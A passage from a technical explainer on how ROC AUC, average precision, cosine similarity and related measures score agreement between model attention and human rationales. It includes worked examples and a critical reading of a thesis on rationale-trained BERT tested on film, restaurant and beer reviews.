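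The chance level has to be calculated the same way as the score, either averaged over texts or pooled. For average precision, uniform attention gets 0.20 on the short text and 0.05 on the long one, an average of 0.125. The prevalence in the pooled list is 7/110, or 0.064. If a researcher averaged the scores over texts but used the pooled prevalence as the baseline, uniform attention would appear to score nearly twice the chance level.

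### The trapezoid rule

Average precision treats the precision-recall curve as a series of steps. Many programs instead connect neighbouring points with straight lines and add up the areas of the trapezoids below. According to the documentation for *average_precision_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, this method can give scores that are too high. The function used straight lines until version 0.19, so scores from earlier versions may not be comparable with later ones.

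The error is very large when attention is uniform. The model then produces a single point, with recall 1 and precision 0.2, and scikit-learn adds a starting point with recall 0 and precision 1 to draw a curve. The area under the straight line between them is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.60, three times the average precision of 0.2.

| | Average precision | Trapezoid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.58 |
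| Model B | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Uniform attention | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Random order without ties, on average | 0.37 | 0.29 |

By the trapezoid rule, a model that treats all the tokens alike comes first, and model B does no better than a random order.

*The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) shows that it is incorrect to connect points on a precision-recall curve with straight lines. Under uniform attention, for example, all the tokens are tied, so selecting half of them means picking five at random. On average, this finds one of the two marked tokens, for a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 0.2. The straight line gives a precision of 0.6 at that recall, which random tie-breaking cannot achieve on average.

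Large groups of tied scores are fairly common, even though attention is rarely exactly uniform. For example, ferret has an option that replaces every negative score with zero, which can create ties. It computes the precision-recall area by the trapezoid rule, which gives 0.80 if one marked token has a positive score and the other nine tokens all have zero. Average precision gives 0.60 for the same scores.

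Without ties, the trapezoid rule errs in the other direction and cannot give a higher score than average precision. Precision always rises, or stays at 1, when the threshold reaches a marked token. The trapezoid rule averages the values before and after the rise, while average precision uses only the value after it. Pieke used the trapezoid rule by passing scikit-learn's precision-recall curve to the library's general area function. For one short text from the emotion dataset, the thesis reports areas of 0.417, 0.196 and 0.238 for three models. These areas, and the ROC AUCs reported with them, exactly match a text of 13 tokens in which the two marked tokens rank second and third in the first model, third and seventh in the second, and second and seventh in the third. Average precision for the same rankings would be 0.58, 0.31 and 0.39. The order of the models is the same, but the thesis's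 values are not comparable with the average precision that Ferreira and colleagues used.

*Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) evaluated ten tools that compute the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which researchers had used in more than 3,000 published studies. The tools ranked classifiers differently, and some gave overly optimistic results. A paper that reports this area should therefore name the function that computed it.

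### Token F1 and intersection over union

Some models select a set of tokens instead of scoring every one. DeYoung and colleagues evaluate these models with two measures that compare the selected tokens with the ones annotators marked. Researchers also apply these measures to token scores after choosing a cut-off, such as keeping the two highest-scoring tokens.

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. Intersection over union is the measure Bang and colleagues used for images, applied here to tokens instead of pixels. In the ten-token example, which model does better depends on the cut-off.

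| | Token F1 | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, top two tokens | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Model B, top two tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Model A, top four tokens | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Model B, top four tokens | 0.67 | 0.50 |

DeYoung and colleagues apply intersection over union to spans (unbroken stretches of text). They consider exact matches too strict, because one extra token breaks the match but usually doesn't change the meaning. A selected span counts as correct if its intersection over union with any marked span is more than 0.5, and they compute an F1 score from the number of correct spans. If the annotator marked ten tokens in a row, a selection of six of them plus one neighbouring token counts as correct because its intersection over union is 6/11, but a selection of exactly five of the ten scores 5/10, which is not above the threshold.

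Token F1 and span-based F1 can rank models differently. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that first selects tokens from a film review and then classifies the review from those tokens alone. When they trained its selection step on human rationales, it had a token F1 of 0.285 and a span-based F1 of 0.124. Training only on the labels raised token F1 to 0.322 but lowered span-based F1 to 0.012. The second version probably picked out scattered words, many of them marked by annotators, but almost never enough of one marked phrase to pass the threshold.

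Both measures are still in common use, but Muscato and colleagues criticize them for ignoring degrees of importance, depending on fixed thresholds, and giving no credit for choosing a different word with the same meaning. Their results suggest how sensitive the 0.5 threshold is. They trained an English hate speech model to predict hidden parts of the human rationales before it learned the labels. When they switched from words that a majority of annotators marked to words that any annotator marked, the model's token F1 rose only from 0.504 to 0.534, while its F1 based on intersection over union rose from 0.141 to 0.495.

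## Why the three scores disagree

In the ten-token example, model A ranks the marked tokens first and last, and model B ranks them third and fourth. Model B has the higher ROC AUC, but model A has the higher average precision and cosine similarity. The same ranking mistake lowers ROC AUC and average precision by different amounts, and cosine similarity can change even when the ranking doesn't.

### What a mistake costs

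Both ranking measures follow from one count: for each marked token, how many unmarked tokens rank above it. If there are no ties,

ROC AUC = 1 − (1/m) × Σ_k u_k / (n − m),

AP = 1 − (1/m) × Σ_k u_k / r_k,

where u_k is the number of unmarked tokens above the k-th marked token and r_k is that token's rank. As before, n is the number of tokens and m the number that people marked. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove a general version of this relationship. ROC AUC divides each count by the number of unmarked tokens in the whole text, while average precision divides it by the number of tokens down to that rank.

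| | Unmarked tokens above it | Cost in ROC AUC | Cost in average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, rank 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A, rank 10 | 8 | 8/8 = 1.00 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Model B, rank 3 | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Model B, rank 4 | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

Two unmarked tokens rank above both of B's marked tokens. These two are only a quarter of the unmarked tokens in the text, but they make up half or more of the tokens at the top of the list. B therefore loses an average of 0.25 in ROC AUC and 0.58 in average precision. A loses an average of 0.50 in ROC AUC and 0.40 in average precision.

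Correcting a single ranking error shows the same difference. Suppose a model ranks the two marked tokens second and tenth. Moving either of them up one place puts one more of the 16 pairs in the right order, which adds 0.06 to ROC AUC. Average precision rises by 0.25 if the second-ranked token moves to first place, but only by 0.01 if the last one moves to ninth. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that every such correction raises ROC AUC by the same amount, while corrections at higher scores raise precision-recall area more. The claim about higher scores has small exceptions when average precision is computed on a short text. With marked tokens at ranks 6 and 8, moving up the lower one gains slightly more (0.018 against 0.017).

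If ROC AUC and average precision rank two models in opposite orders, the models' curves cross. Davis and Goadrich proved that one model's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere if and only if the same is true of their precision-recall curves, so a model that was better throughout would score at least as high on both. Model A's ROC curve is higher until the threshold has selected a quarter of the unmarked tokens, and B's is higher after that. Which model agrees better with the annotators therefore depends on which part of the ranking matters.

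### How score sizes change the cosine

With yes-or-no marks, the formula for cosine similarity reduces to

cosine = M / (√m × L),

where M is the total attention on the marked tokens and L = √(Σ_i s_i²) is the length of the attention vector. For two models on the same text, √m is the same, so a model can have a higher cosine because it gives the marked tokens more attention or because its attention vector is shorter.

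The length L measures how concentrated the attention is. If the weights add up to 1, L is 1 when a single token gets all the weight and 1/√n when all n tokens get the same weight (0.32 for ten tokens). The table shows the results of the formula for both models and for altered versions of their weights. The squared versions are the squares of the original weights, rescaled to add up to 1.

| | Attention on marked tokens | Length | Cosine | ROC AUC | Average precision |
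|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Model A, squared | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Model B, more even | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Model B, squared | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

The "more even" version lowers B's two highest weights, both on unmarked tokens, from 0.20 and 0.18 to 0.14 and 0.13. The freed weight is spread over the other six unmarked tokens, which end up with 0.10, 0.09, 0.09, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.06. The marked tokens' weights and the ranking of all ten tokens don't change. The cosine still rises from 0.46 to 0.50, because the attention vector has a smaller norm.

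Squaring B's weights has the opposite effect and lowers its cosine to 0.34, while squaring A's weights raises its cosine slightly. Repeated squaring would eventually move all the attention to the top token, so the cosine would approach 1/√m (0.71 here) if that token is marked and 0 if it isn't. Repeatedly taking square roots would make the attention uniform and bring either model's cosine to 0.45.

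If a researcher squares the weights before comparing them with the marks, the model still makes the same predictions from the same evidence, yet its cosine drops by about a quarter. Training can produce the same change. Attention weights come from exponentials, so doubling the length of a head's query vector has the same effect as squaring the weights and rescaling them. Two heads that rank every token identically can therefore have different cosines just because one has longer queries.

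Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average before taking the cosine, solves part of this problem because shuffled scores have an average correlation of 0 at any prevalence. Model A has a correlation of 0.61 and model B has 0.15. But correlation still depends on how evenly the model spreads its attention, and the more even version of B reaches 0.32.

### The same problem in predicting eye movements

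Researchers who predict fixations, the points in a picture where people's eyes rest, found these disagreements earlier. Bylinskii and colleagues analysed eight measures for comparing fixation models with eye-tracking data. ROC AUC depends only on the order of the pixels' scores, so low scores on pixels where nobody looked reduce it only slightly, as long as the fixated pixels score higher.

Those low scores do reduce normalized scanpath saliency (NSS). NSS subtracts a map's average score from each pixel's score, divides by the standard deviation, and averages the results over the fixated pixels. With yes-or-no marks, it equals the Pearson correlation multiplied by a factor that depends only on prevalence, so it is closely related to cosine similarity.

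Bylinskii and colleagues also tested how much each measure worsens when a map misses places where people looked. They took the human fixation maps and set a random quarter of the pixels with above-average values to zero. ROC AUC worsened by 17% of the distance between its practical maximum and chance, NSS by 19% and Pearson correlation by 15%. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions, worsened by 122%, so the damaged human map scored worse than a map with the same value everywhere. KL divergence heavily penalizes predictions close to zero in places where people looked. An attribution method that gives some marked words a score of zero would do similarly badly on it.

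On a public benchmark of 300 images, ROC AUC, NSS, Pearson correlation and two other measures ranked models similarly, with pairwise rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.98. That agreement is reassuring when separating good models from poor ones, but it doesn't settle which of two models of similar quality is better. ROC AUC had also begun to saturate, with scores too close together to distinguish the better models. Bylinskii and colleagues recommended NSS or Pearson correlation instead, and Borji (2018), in *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era*, reported that the benchmark would soon rank models by NSS.

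In *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017) traced much of the disagreement to evaluating one map per model on every measure. They treated a model as a probability distribution over where a person will look, and worked out which map should score best on each measure if that distribution is right. For ROC AUC, any map that ranks the pixels by probability is optimal. For NSS, the map should be the probabilities. For Pearson correlation, it should be a blurred version of them, because researchers blur the human fixations before computing the correlation.

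The test covered six models and 1,003 images that 15 people had viewed. For the best model, DeepGaze II, the probability map and a version with the same ranking but evenly distributed scores both had a ROC AUC of 0.884, but NSS was 2.49 for the probability map and 1.33 for the other version. Using the wrong kind of map could even reverse a comparison. On Pearson correlation, SalGAN beat DeepGaze II by 0.749 to 0.733 when both used probability maps, but DeepGaze II won by 0.807 to 0.765 with the blurred maps. When each measure used its own kind of map, all of them ranked the six models in the same order.

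The same reasoning shows which scores maximize the expected cosine similarity. If token i has probability q_i of being marked and the number of marks is fixed, the expected cosine is Σ_i s_i q_i / (√m × L). This is largest when the scores are proportional to the probabilities. Attribution scores, however, are meant to measure how much the model uses each token, not to predict the marks. For example, every annotator might mark "rude" even though it barely affects the model's output, because "cold" is enough to determine the label. A faithful score for "rude" would then be low, which would reduce the cosine.

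Kümmerer and colleagues' diagnosis applies to rationales, but their remedy of converting a model's output into the form each measure requires does not. The conversion is fair for a model of eye movements because that model is supposed to predict what people do. Converting attribution scores to raise their agreement with human annotations would make them better predictions of the annotations, but not a better account of the model.

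### Which ranking measure to use when few tokens are marked

Annotators usually mark a small part of a text, so positives are rare, and many researchers believe that precision-recall area is the better measure in such cases. Davis and Goadrich, who are often cited for this view, warned that ROC curves can make performance look too good when negatives far outnumber positives. They compared two rankings of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The first had a ROC AUC of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514. The second had a higher ROC AUC, 0.875, but a precision-recall area of 0.038. The first did better on precision-recall because it placed more than half of the positives near the top.

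In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated two classifiers with the same ROC AUC of 0.8, only one of which ranked mostly positives at the top. When the other had found 500 of 1,000 positives, it had also selected 16% of the negatives. With 1,000 negatives, that is 160 false alarms, and about 75% of the selected items are correct. With 10,000 negatives, the ROC curve is the same, but there are 1,600 false alarms and only about 25% of the selected items are correct.

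ROC and precision-recall scores also ranked two programs in opposite orders on real data. On a set of 111 genes for microRNAs (small regulatory molecules) among 13,444 other candidates, RNAmicro had the highest ROC AUC, 0.886, compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder. But MiRFinder's area under the precision-recall curve was about twice RNAmicro's, 0.106 compared with 0.054.

A long review with few marked tokens shows the same effect. Suppose annotators marked 10 of its 1,000 tokens, and a model ranks 50 unmarked tokens first and then all 10 marked ones. ROC AUC is 0.95, because each marked token outranks 940 of the 990 unmarked ones, but average precision is 0.10. If a reader were shown the 10 highest-scoring tokens as the model's rationale, none of them would be tokens the annotators marked.

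McDermott and colleagues reject the general claim that precision-recall area is better when positives are rare. They argue that the choice of measure for comparing models should depend on which improvements raise it, not on how high its values are. The costs above show that the two measures weight mistakes at the top differently at any prevalence. Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulations fit this account, since precision-recall area separated their two classifiers on the balanced data too. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the general claim, 167 of them without citing a source. Many others cited Davis and Goadrich, who recommended looking at precision-recall curves but did not argue that the area under them is a better score.

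Researchers still disagree about which measure to use when positives are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing measures, describes ROC AUC as potentially deceptive when positives are very rare and precision-recall curves as often more informative. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of screening for a heart condition, reports both average precision and ROC AUC but uses average precision to choose between models, partly because a screening tool acts on the top of the list. McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC AUC for early screening, because a missed patient is the most serious error and may be far down the list. So even researchers who agree on what the measures do can disagree about which errors matter in an application.

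For rationales, McDermott and colleagues seem right that rarity alone doesn't decide which score to use. The choice depends on how people will use the results. If a reader sees only the few highest-scoring words, the task resembles a web search, for which McDermott and colleagues themselves recommend precision-recall area. If a researcher wants to know whether the model gives low scores to any of the marked evidence, mistakes near the bottom of the ranking matter as much as those near the top, and ROC AUC is the better choice.

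They also identify a risk in pooling tokens from different kinds of text. In one experiment they simulated two groups of cases, with 5% positives in one and 1% in the other, and repeatedly chose whichever small random change to the ranking most improved the overall score. Choosing by ROC AUC improved the ranking in both groups, whereas choosing by precision-recall area improved it in the group with more positives and made it worse in the other. Selecting an attribution method by its pooled average precision could likewise favour texts in which annotators marked many words. The size of this effect is unclear, because the theorem behind the experiment assumes that scores are accurate probabilities, which attention weights are not. Computing average precision separately for each text avoids this trade-off between texts.

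### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Do marked tokens rank above unmarked ones, all the way down the list? | ROC AUC | 0.5 |
| Are the tokens at the top of the list marked? | Average precision | Random rankings of the same texts |
| How much of the attention is on marked tokens? | Total attention on marked tokens | Prevalence |
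| Do the sizes of the scores match the marks? | Cosine similarity | Uniform and shuffled scores |

Cosine similarity measures only indirectly how much attention the marked tokens receive, because it also depends on how the model spreads the rest. The total attention on the marked tokens is easier to interpret. Xia, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments*, describe an equivalent measure for eye movements, the share of a map's total score that falls on fixated points. The chance level for total attention is the prevalence of marked tokens, whether attention is uniform or shuffled. In the ten-token example, chance is 0.20, model A scores 0.61 and model B scores 0.23. Cosine similarity is still useful when the marks are graded.

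The choice of measure also affects whether a possible shortcut is visible. If a model ranks "waiter" first in the 1,000-token review and the ten marked words next, ROC AUC is 0.999, which looks like near-perfect agreement, and average precision is 0.80. The cosine depends on how much attention "waiter" gets. If it gets 0.10 and the marked words get about 0.09 each, the cosine is 0.94. If it gets 0.50 and the marked words get about 0.05 each, the cosine falls to 0.30, although the ranking is the same. A low cosine with a high ROC AUC is therefore a good reason to check which unmarked words score highest, then remove them and see whether the prediction changes.

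## Reading the scores on unfamiliar data: film, restaurant and beer reviews

Agreement scores can change on a new dataset even if the model is as good as before at telling marked words from unmarked ones. This can happen when people mark a larger or smaller share of the words in the new texts.

To isolate this effect, we can replace each of model B's eight unmarked tokens in the ten-token example with five copies, each with the token's original weight. Dividing every weight by the new total makes the weights add up to 1 again and doesn't affect any of the three measures. For comparison, the last column keeps the ten original tokens and adds 32 filler words with almost no weight.

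| | Original text | Five copies of each unmarked token | 32 filler words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 | 42 | 42 |
| Prevalence | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| ROC AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Average precision | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Average precision, random order | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Cosine similarity, uniform attention | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Cosine similarity, shuffled scores | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

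With the copies, each marked token still ranks above three quarters of the unmarked ones, so ROC AUC stays at 0.75. But the number of unmarked tokens ranked above the marked ones rises from two to ten, average precision falls to less than a third of its old value, and cosine similarity halves. Someone who saw only average precision and cosine similarity would think that agreement had collapsed, although the model does slightly better than chance on both texts.

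ROC AUC isn't safe to compare across datasets either. When unmarked tokens are added, it stays the same only if they are as hard to rank as the existing ones. Adding filler words that the model ranks below both marked tokens raises it from 0.75 to 0.95, even though the marked tokens remain in third and fourth place.

Real datasets differ by at least this much. In the four datasets that Herrewijnen and colleagues used for training, the marks cover 6% of the tokens in full film reviews, 25% in newspaper comments, 43% in posts checked for hate speech and 46% in short film-review snippets. The marks in the snippets come from an automatic rule rather than directly from annotators. The cosine similarity of uniform attention would range from about 0.24 to 0.68 across these datasets.

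### The Utrecht experiment

In a thesis at Utrecht University, Pieke examined whether rationale training helps BERT on unfamiliar data. Pieke trained all the models on 1,200 film reviews, then tested them on 300 other film reviews, on restaurant reviews from Yelp and on beer reviews from BeerAdvocate.

| | Film | Restaurant | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews for testing accuracy | 300 | 4,281 | 12,025 |
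| Average length in words | 398 (after cutting) | 71 | 128 |
| Human marks | One annotator | Up to three annotators, averaged | One set per review, for 547 reviews |
| Reported share of words marked | 10% | 57% | 20% |
| What the label describes | The whole film | The whole visit | The beer's look, aroma or palate |

The restaurant marks come from *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification* (Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2020), a crud-sourcing study that compared the words people focus on with those neural networks focus on. Pieke kept only the marks of annotators who chose the majority label, and dropped reviews where that label contradicted the star rating. This avoids mixing marks for opposite conclusions, but also removes the most ambiguous reviews.

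In early trials, every model did better on restaurant reviews than on film reviews, so Pieke added beer reviews as a harder test. They are harder partly because each label rates one aspect of a beer, while the models were trained to judge whole films. For example, one reviewer praised a beer's pale golden colour and frothy head but complained that it felt thin and tasted watery. This review appeared twice in the data, labelled positive for look and negative for palate. Pieke removed such duplicates, but other beer reviews are still labelled by aspect, and the models are not given the aspect.

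### The training penalty

Rationale training adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = label loss + λ × attention penalty.

The label loss is small if the model gives a high probability to the correct label. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. For a single review, the penalty is

attention penalty = (1/H) × Σ_g Σ_i (a_gi − t_i)²,

where a_gi is the attention that the classification token pays to token i in head g of the last layer, and H is the number of heads that the penalty covers. The target t_i is the token's human mark divided by the sum of all the marks in the review, so the targets add up to 1, as attention weights do. If a review has 40 marked tokens, the target is 1/40 for each of them and 0 for every other token.

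Pieke trained four kinds of model, each with six random seeds:

- The rationale-trained model used the full loss, with the human marks as targets.
- Plain BERT used only the label loss.
- The marked-words-only model also used only the label loss, but Pieke hid every unmarked word in its training reviews. Most of the beer reviews have no marks, so it must have read those in full during testing.
- The flipped-marks model used the full loss with the targets reversed, so that training rewarded attention to the words that people had not marked.

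The flipped-marks model was meant to separate the effect of the human marks from the effect of having any penalty, but it is an imperfect control. Pieke points out that its targets cover about nine times as many words, since people marked only a tenth of each film review. Pieke also chose λ and the number of heads separately for each model, ending up with λ = 0.6 and ten of the 12 heads for the rationale-trained model, but λ = 1.4 and two heads for the flipped-marks model. In later work, Herrewijnen and colleagues replaced the marked words with the same number of randomly chosen ones, and often found similar gains in performance.

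### Accuracy

The table gives the average accuracy over six seeds in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| | Rationale-trained | Plain BERT | Marked words only | Flipped marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 84.6 (2.4) | 82.8 (3.2) | 66.0 (6.7) | 86.0 (0.1) |
| Restaurant | 96.0 (0.6) | 95.0 (0.8) | 92.6 (3.3) | 95.1 (0.6) |
| Beer | 65.6 (1.6) | 65.0 (1.9) | 66.0 (4.9) | 63.8 (0.9) |

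The rationale-trained model is slightly more accurate than plain BERT on all three kinds of review. Pieke ran no significance tests on the gains, because six seeds seemed too few. Going by the standard deviations, the gain is about two and a half times its standard error on restaurant reviews, about equal to it on film reviews, and smaller than it on beer reviews. Rationale training raised accuracy substantially with 200 or fewer training reviews, but plain BERT began to catch up from about 400.

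On film reviews, the flipped-marks model has the highest accuracy, so a model trained with the penalty can be accurate even when the penalty points away from the human marks. The marked-words-only model does much worse there because it classified most film reviews as negative and found only 31% of the positive ones. On beer reviews, the four models are within about two points of each other in accuracy. The marked-words-only model has the highest accuracy but the lowest F1 score, 0.563, compared with 0.689 to 0.696 for the others.

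### Agreement with the human marks

Pieke then compared the attention weights with the human marks. The last column, which isn't in the thesis, shows chance levels calculated by applying the formulas to the reported lengths and shares of marked words. For cosine similarity, it shows the score for uniform attention instead.

| Reviews | Measure | Rationale-trained | Plain BERT | Marked words only | Flipped marks | Chance level |
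|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | ROC AUC | 0.772 | 0.660 | 0.549 | 0.351 | 0.5 |
| Film | Precision-recall area | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.103 | 0.064 | about 0.1 |
| Film | Cosine similarity | 0.097 | 0.040 | 0.114 | 0.084 | about 0.3 |
| Restaurant | ROC AUC | 0.668 | 0.574 | 0.578 | 0.515 | 0.5 |
| Restaurant | Precision-recall area | 0.336 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.251 | unclear |
| Restaurant | Cosine similarity | 0.232 | 0.168 | 0.284 | 0.229 | unclear |
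| Beer | ROC AUC | 0.470 | 0.442 | 0.490 | 0.443 | 0.5 |
| Beer | Precision-recall area | 0.151 | 0.142 | 0.161 | 0.140 | about 0.2 |
| Beer | Cosine similarity | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.146 | 0.110 | about 0.45 |

The rationale-trained model scores higher than plain BERT in all nine rows. This is good evidence that the penalty moved the attention weights towards the marks, and that some of the shift carried over to new domains.

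The thesis's prose doesn't always match these figures. It says plain BERT has the lowest agreement of the four models on all three measures, but on film reviews plain BERT has a higher ROC AUC and precision-recall area than both the marked-words-only and flipped-marks models. One passage gives the flipped-marks model the highest cosine similarity on film and restaurant reviews, while the next gives the marked-words-only model the highest on every dataset, which the figures support.

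Pieke also trained models to detect emotions in short texts. For each of the five emotions, the rationale-trained model agreed most with the human marks on all three measures. This result covers only texts from the same source as the training data, because the unfamiliar texts, which were Reddit comments, had no human marks.

### The same figures against chance

Pieke doesn't compare the scores with chance levels, but the comparison matters for beer reviews, where every model has a ROC AUC below 0.5. All four therefore tend to rank the marked words below the unmarked ones, and their precision-recall areas are also below chance. The rationale-trained model's 0.470 improves on plain BERT's 0.442, and the small spread across seeds suggests that the improvement is real. But this improvement doesn't show that the model attends to the words people consider important in a beer review.

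The mismatch in labels probably explains part of the low agreement. If an annotator marked the words about a beer's look, a model trained on film reviews may give more weight to the verdict on its taste, which could be reasonable for the question the model learned to answer. The low agreement would then reflect a difference between the two tasks rather than the model's use of a shortcut.

On film reviews, the marked-words-only model's precision-recall area is 0.103, which is what a random order would give. Plain BERT scores slightly above that, and the rationale-trained model scores nearly twice the chance value.

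Raw scores can be misleading when compared between film and restaurant reviews. For the rationale-trained model, cosine similarity rises from 0.097 to 0.232 and precision-recall area from 0.191 to 0.336, which would suggest much closer agreement with people on the unfamiliar restaurant reviews, but ROC AUC falls from 0.772 to 0.668. For plain BERT, cosine similarity quadruples while ROC AUC falls from 0.660 to 0.574. Higher prevalence in the restaurant reviews can produce this pattern, because it raises cosine similarity and precision-recall area even when the ranking does not improve.

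The size of the effect is uncertain because the reported prevalence for restaurant reviews doesn't fit the other figures. If people marked 40 of a review's 70 words (57%), the worst possible ranking would put all 30 unmarked words first. Precision would then rise from 1/31 at the first marked word to 40/70 at the last, giving a precision-recall area of about 0.36. All four reported areas are lower than this, although all four ROC AUCs are above 0.5. Differences in prevalence between reviews can't explain the gap, because the worst-case area rises faster and faster with prevalence, so these differences would raise its average.

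The comparison must therefore have counted fewer than 57% of the words as marked. Pieke had to convert the averaged marks to yes-or-no marks for the two ranking measures, and the thesis doesn't give the threshold. Perhaps the 57% includes every word that at least one annotator marked, while the comparison used a stricter rule. The flipped-marks model gives a rough estimate of the true chance level. Its ROC AUC of 0.515 is almost what a random order would give, so its precision-recall area of 0.251 should be close to chance as well. The rationale-trained model's 0.336 is about a third above that level, a smaller advantage than on film reviews.

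### Why training on the wrong words raised the cosine

The flipped-marks model has a higher cosine similarity to the human marks than plain BERT on all three kinds of review. This is odd, because it was trained to attend to the words that humans did not mark. On film reviews, its cosine similarity is 0.084, about twice plain BERT's 0.040, even though its ROC AUC of 0.351 means that it usually ranks marked words below unmarked ones.

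Pieke questions cosine similarity because the marked-words-only model scores highest on it for every dataset, although that model is the weakest classifier on film and restaurant reviews. Pieke suggests that the many zeros in the human marks distort the result. But a poor classifier can still agree well with people, so the model's low accuracy isn't evidence against the measure. The flipped-marks model gives better reason to doubt it, because that model's ranking of the words is known to be worse.

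The likely explanation is that the penalty taught this model to spread its attention more evenly. With yes-or-no marks, the penalty for one head can be written as

Σ_i (a_i − t_i)² = L² − 2M/m + 1/m,

where M is again the total attention on the m marked tokens and L the length of the attention vector. Spreading attention more evenly makes L smaller, which lowers the penalty whether or not the attention is on the right words. The table gives the penalty for a review of 400 tokens with 40 marked.

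| Where the attention goes | Penalty with the human marks as targets |
|---|---|
| All on one unmarked token | 1.025 |
| All on one marked token | 0.975 |
| Evenly over the 360 unmarked tokens | 0.028 |
| Evenly over all 400 tokens | 0.023 |
| Evenly over the 40 marked tokens | 0 |

A head that starts with all its attention on one token can remove 97% of the penalty by spreading that attention over exactly the words people did not mark. The incentive to spread attention is just as strong if the targets are flipped.

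Plain BERT seems to concentrate its attention. Cosine similarity equals M/(√m × L), where M is the total attention on the marked tokens, m is the number of marked tokens and L is the length of the attention vector. If the 40 marked tokens got a tenth of the attention, which is their share of the text, a cosine of 0.040 would require L to be about 0.4, eight times its value under uniform attention. A single token with a weight of nearly 0.4 would produce that length. The flipped-marks model can double that cosine either by giving the marked words more attention or by having a shorter attention vector, but its low ROC AUC makes the first explanation unlikely.

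The rationale-trained model's cosine similarity on film reviews is more than double plain BERT's, but some of that gain, too, may come from more even attention. Its higher ROC AUC is better evidence that the human marks had an effect, because more even attention doesn't by itself rank marked words above unmarked ones.

Cosine similarity also varies more between seeds than ROC AUC does for the two models with surprising results. On film reviews, the standard deviation of cosine similarity is 0.078 for the marked-words-only model (average 0.114) and 0.036 for the flipped-marks model. For ROC AUC, the standard deviations are 0.047 and 0.018, on much larger averages. Runs with similar rankings may have concentrated their attention to quite different degrees.

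All the cosines on film and beer reviews are far below the cosine for uniform attention. This doesn't mean that the large weights are on the wrong words, since concentrated attention has a low cosine even when its weights are shuffled. To tell whether they are, we would need the cosine for shuffled weights, which depends on the individual attention weights.

### Disagreement from one review to the next

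The three measures rank individual reviews differently, which the averages don't show. Pieke calculated rank correlations for the rationale-trained model. A correlation of 1 means two measures put the reviews in the same order, from most to least agreement, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Pair of measures | Restaurant | Beer |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity and precision-recall area | 0.67 | 0.66 |
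| Cosine similarity and ROC AUC | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| ROC AUC and precision-recall area | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Differences in prevalence, the share of words that people marked in each review, can explain why precision-recall area correlates with cosine similarity but has little in common with ROC AUC. Under uniform attention, a review with prevalence p has a cosine similarity of √p and an average precision of p. Both rise with p, so their rank correlation across reviews is exactly 1, even though the attention weights don't depend on the text. The trapezoid rule that Pieke used gives a precision-recall area of (1 + p)/2, which also rises with p. ROC AUC is 0.5 for every review, so it can't correlate with either measure.

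The correlation of 0.67 is therefore weak evidence that cosine similarity and precision-recall area detect the same kind of agreement. Both scores may partly reflect how much each annotator tended to mark. Subtracting each review's chance level before ranking the reviews would remove most of this effect. Another option is to compute the correlations separately for reviews with similar prevalence.

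The three measures differ widely on one restaurant review in the thesis. The reviewer liked the food but complained about the parking, and the correct label is positive. The rationale-trained model predicted this label with a confidence of 0.69. Its ROC AUC was 0.918, its precision-recall area 0.176 and its cosine similarity 0.101. The ROC AUC indicates excellent agreement, while the other two scores indicate very little. This can happen if people marked only a few words and the model ranks them above most of the text but gives several unmarked words much more attention. According to Pieke, the model also attended to the negative parts of the review.

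### Does the disagreement mean that the model ignores the marked words?

Pieke takes the weak correlations as a reason to doubt how far the rationale-trained model uses the rationales when it classifies unfamiliar reviews. The doubt may be justified, but the correlations don't support it, because the measures can disagree just as much when a model certainly uses the marked words.

For example, a simple classifier might give each word a number and call a review negative if the numbers add up to more than 0.5. The attribution scores are these same numbers, so they are completely faithful. The table describes two reviews, and the numbers in each add up to 1.

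| | Short review | Long review |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 10 | 40 |
| Scores of the marked words | 0.60, 0.01 | 0.145, 0.135, 0.125, 0.115 |
| Highest scores of unmarked words | 0.08, 0.07 | 0.30, 0.15 |
| ROC AUC | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Average precision | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Total without the marked words | 0.39 | 0.48 |

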